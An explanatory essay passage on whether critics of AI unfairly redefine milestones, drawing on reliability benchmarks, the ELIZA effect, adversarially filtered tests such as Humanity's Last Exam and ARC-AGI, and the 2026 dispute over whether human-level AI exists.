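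Unreliable performance also weakens the evidence. If a machine solves a problem on one attempt and fails a nearly identical one on the next, it may not have the ability the problem was meant to test. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google set out to measure this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). Its 544 questions need only common sense or ordinary perception, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answers them several times.

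The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and all the variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best performance and what it achieved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. About three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text. Models still make these errors in a year when AI has produced a computer-checked proof of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis.

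Repeating the test explains part of the fall, because a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. People also miscount mugs sometimes, so their scores would fall too. A fair comparison would require testing people the same way before treating 85.8% as a sign that the model is missing something.

People can also make the opposite mistake and see intelligence that isn't there. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. He was alarmed that some users came to believe the program understood them, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. Anyone who had thought that keeping up a conversation required understanding had good reason to raise the standard after seeing how ELIZA worked.

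The same mistake explains only some of ELIZA's 23% in the 2025 experiment. Several interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude or sarcastic. They were judging it against what they expected of a modern chatbot, so ELIZA benefited from being too crude to produce polite replies.

### Tests built out of failures

People can keep raising the standard forever if they always build the next test from what machines still get wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, used a stricter filter. According to SciTechDaily's *Don’t Panic Yet* (2026), its makers tried every question on leading models and removed those that a model answered correctly. GPT-4o then scored 2.7% on the exam. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First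 Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong.

Such tests are useful because developers can't learn what to fix from a saturated one. But the makers designed them so that AI would score low at first, so those low scores don't show that AI is still far from human ability.

Suppose researchers have 100,000 everyday questions, and the best model answers 98% of them. They make a test from the 2,000 it fails, so the model scores zero. A year later, a new model answers 99.9% of the original questions. The researchers make a new test from the 100 it fails, and this model also scores zero. Someone who reads only the headlines will think nothing has changed, although the number of failures has fallen by a factor of 20.

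The low starting score is therefore much less informative than how hard it was to find the failures and how long the test lasts. By that measure, AI has improved quickly. Most approaches failed on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. A model passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within about 16 months of the test's release, and the top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 62.7% in less than six months. The versions aren't strictly comparable, since the third has a different format and scoring rule and companies now compete for the record. Still, each new set of easy puzzles written to defeat AI has lasted less time than the one before.

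A critic who keeps demanding new tests, without saying what result would be enough, can never be proved wrong. This objection doesn't apply to Chollet, because he has said he would stop once nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. He would then have to concede.

### Telling revision from evasion

The cases suggest that a reason for revising a standard is more credible, and less likely to be an excuse, if somebody put it on record before the result. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) warned that high accuracy "would not alone suggest" general AI when models were still failing almost every question. The best models now get most of the questions right with tools, but anyone who repeats the warning is being consistent.

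The new standard should also be one that people meet. One contributor to Humanity's Last Exam said the exam shows that intelligence is about depth, context and specialised expertise. Its questions include translating ancient Palmyrene inscriptions, and almost nobody would count as intelligent by that standard. Critics who demand no mistakes, or expertise in everything, are holding machines to a standard they would not apply to people.

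A good reason for redefining a milestone also implies a prediction. If a machine passed by a narrow trick, it should fail a new test of the same ability, and the critic should be willing to name that test and accept the result. Finally, an honest critic admits having held the earlier view, as Hofstadter did.

| Case | Did the same people change? | Was the reason on record before? | Do people meet the new standard? |
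|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, Hofstadter did | Partly; he had expected the winner to have general intelligence | Yes |
| Turing test | Mostly different people | Yes, from 1964 onwards | Yes, if the standard is a longer conversation |
| ARC-AGI | They changed the test but kept the rule behind it | Yes | Mostly, though the efficiency standard is above a typical player |
| Fields medallists | No clear change in what they valued | Yes, by 1994, though the profession also rewarded solutions | Specialists do, usually after long study |
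| Humanity's First Exam | A new test by a different group | Yes; Marcus and Davis asked for reliability in 2020 | Probably, but people slip too |

None of these is a clear case of evasion. Mathematics comes closest, because what the profession said differed from what it paid for. But people who publish their standards tend to be careful about them, so well-documented cases may make the critics look more consistent than they are. Casual remarks that chess never really counted were what annoyed McCorduck's researchers, and hardly anyone recorded such remarks with a date.

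The same questions help with the 2026 dispute over whether human-level AI already exists. In February, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in Nature that it does. They wrote that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, including Turing's, and that we don't expect any single person to be good at everything. Turing proposed his standard in 1950, so it can't have been lowered to suit current systems.

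Those who disagree can also point to old standards. In 2018 OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Since 2016 AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. Claude Fable 5.2 still falls short of professionals on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it is hard to argue that AI has met either definition. Someone who held one of these definitions in 2020 and says today that AI has not met it is not redefining the milestone.

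As tests of intelligence, these definitions set a standard that no person meets, because no individual outperforms other people at most valuable work, let alone all of it. They are better understood as descriptions of an economic event, and a machine could be as intelligent as a person long before that event happened. Much of the dispute therefore comes from using "human-level" for both that level of intelligence and the event.

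People can also redefine milestones to make them easier for AI to reach. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it highlighted the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. The result is remarkable, but OpenAI defines AGI in terms of work, not puzzles. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no Astra result on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks.
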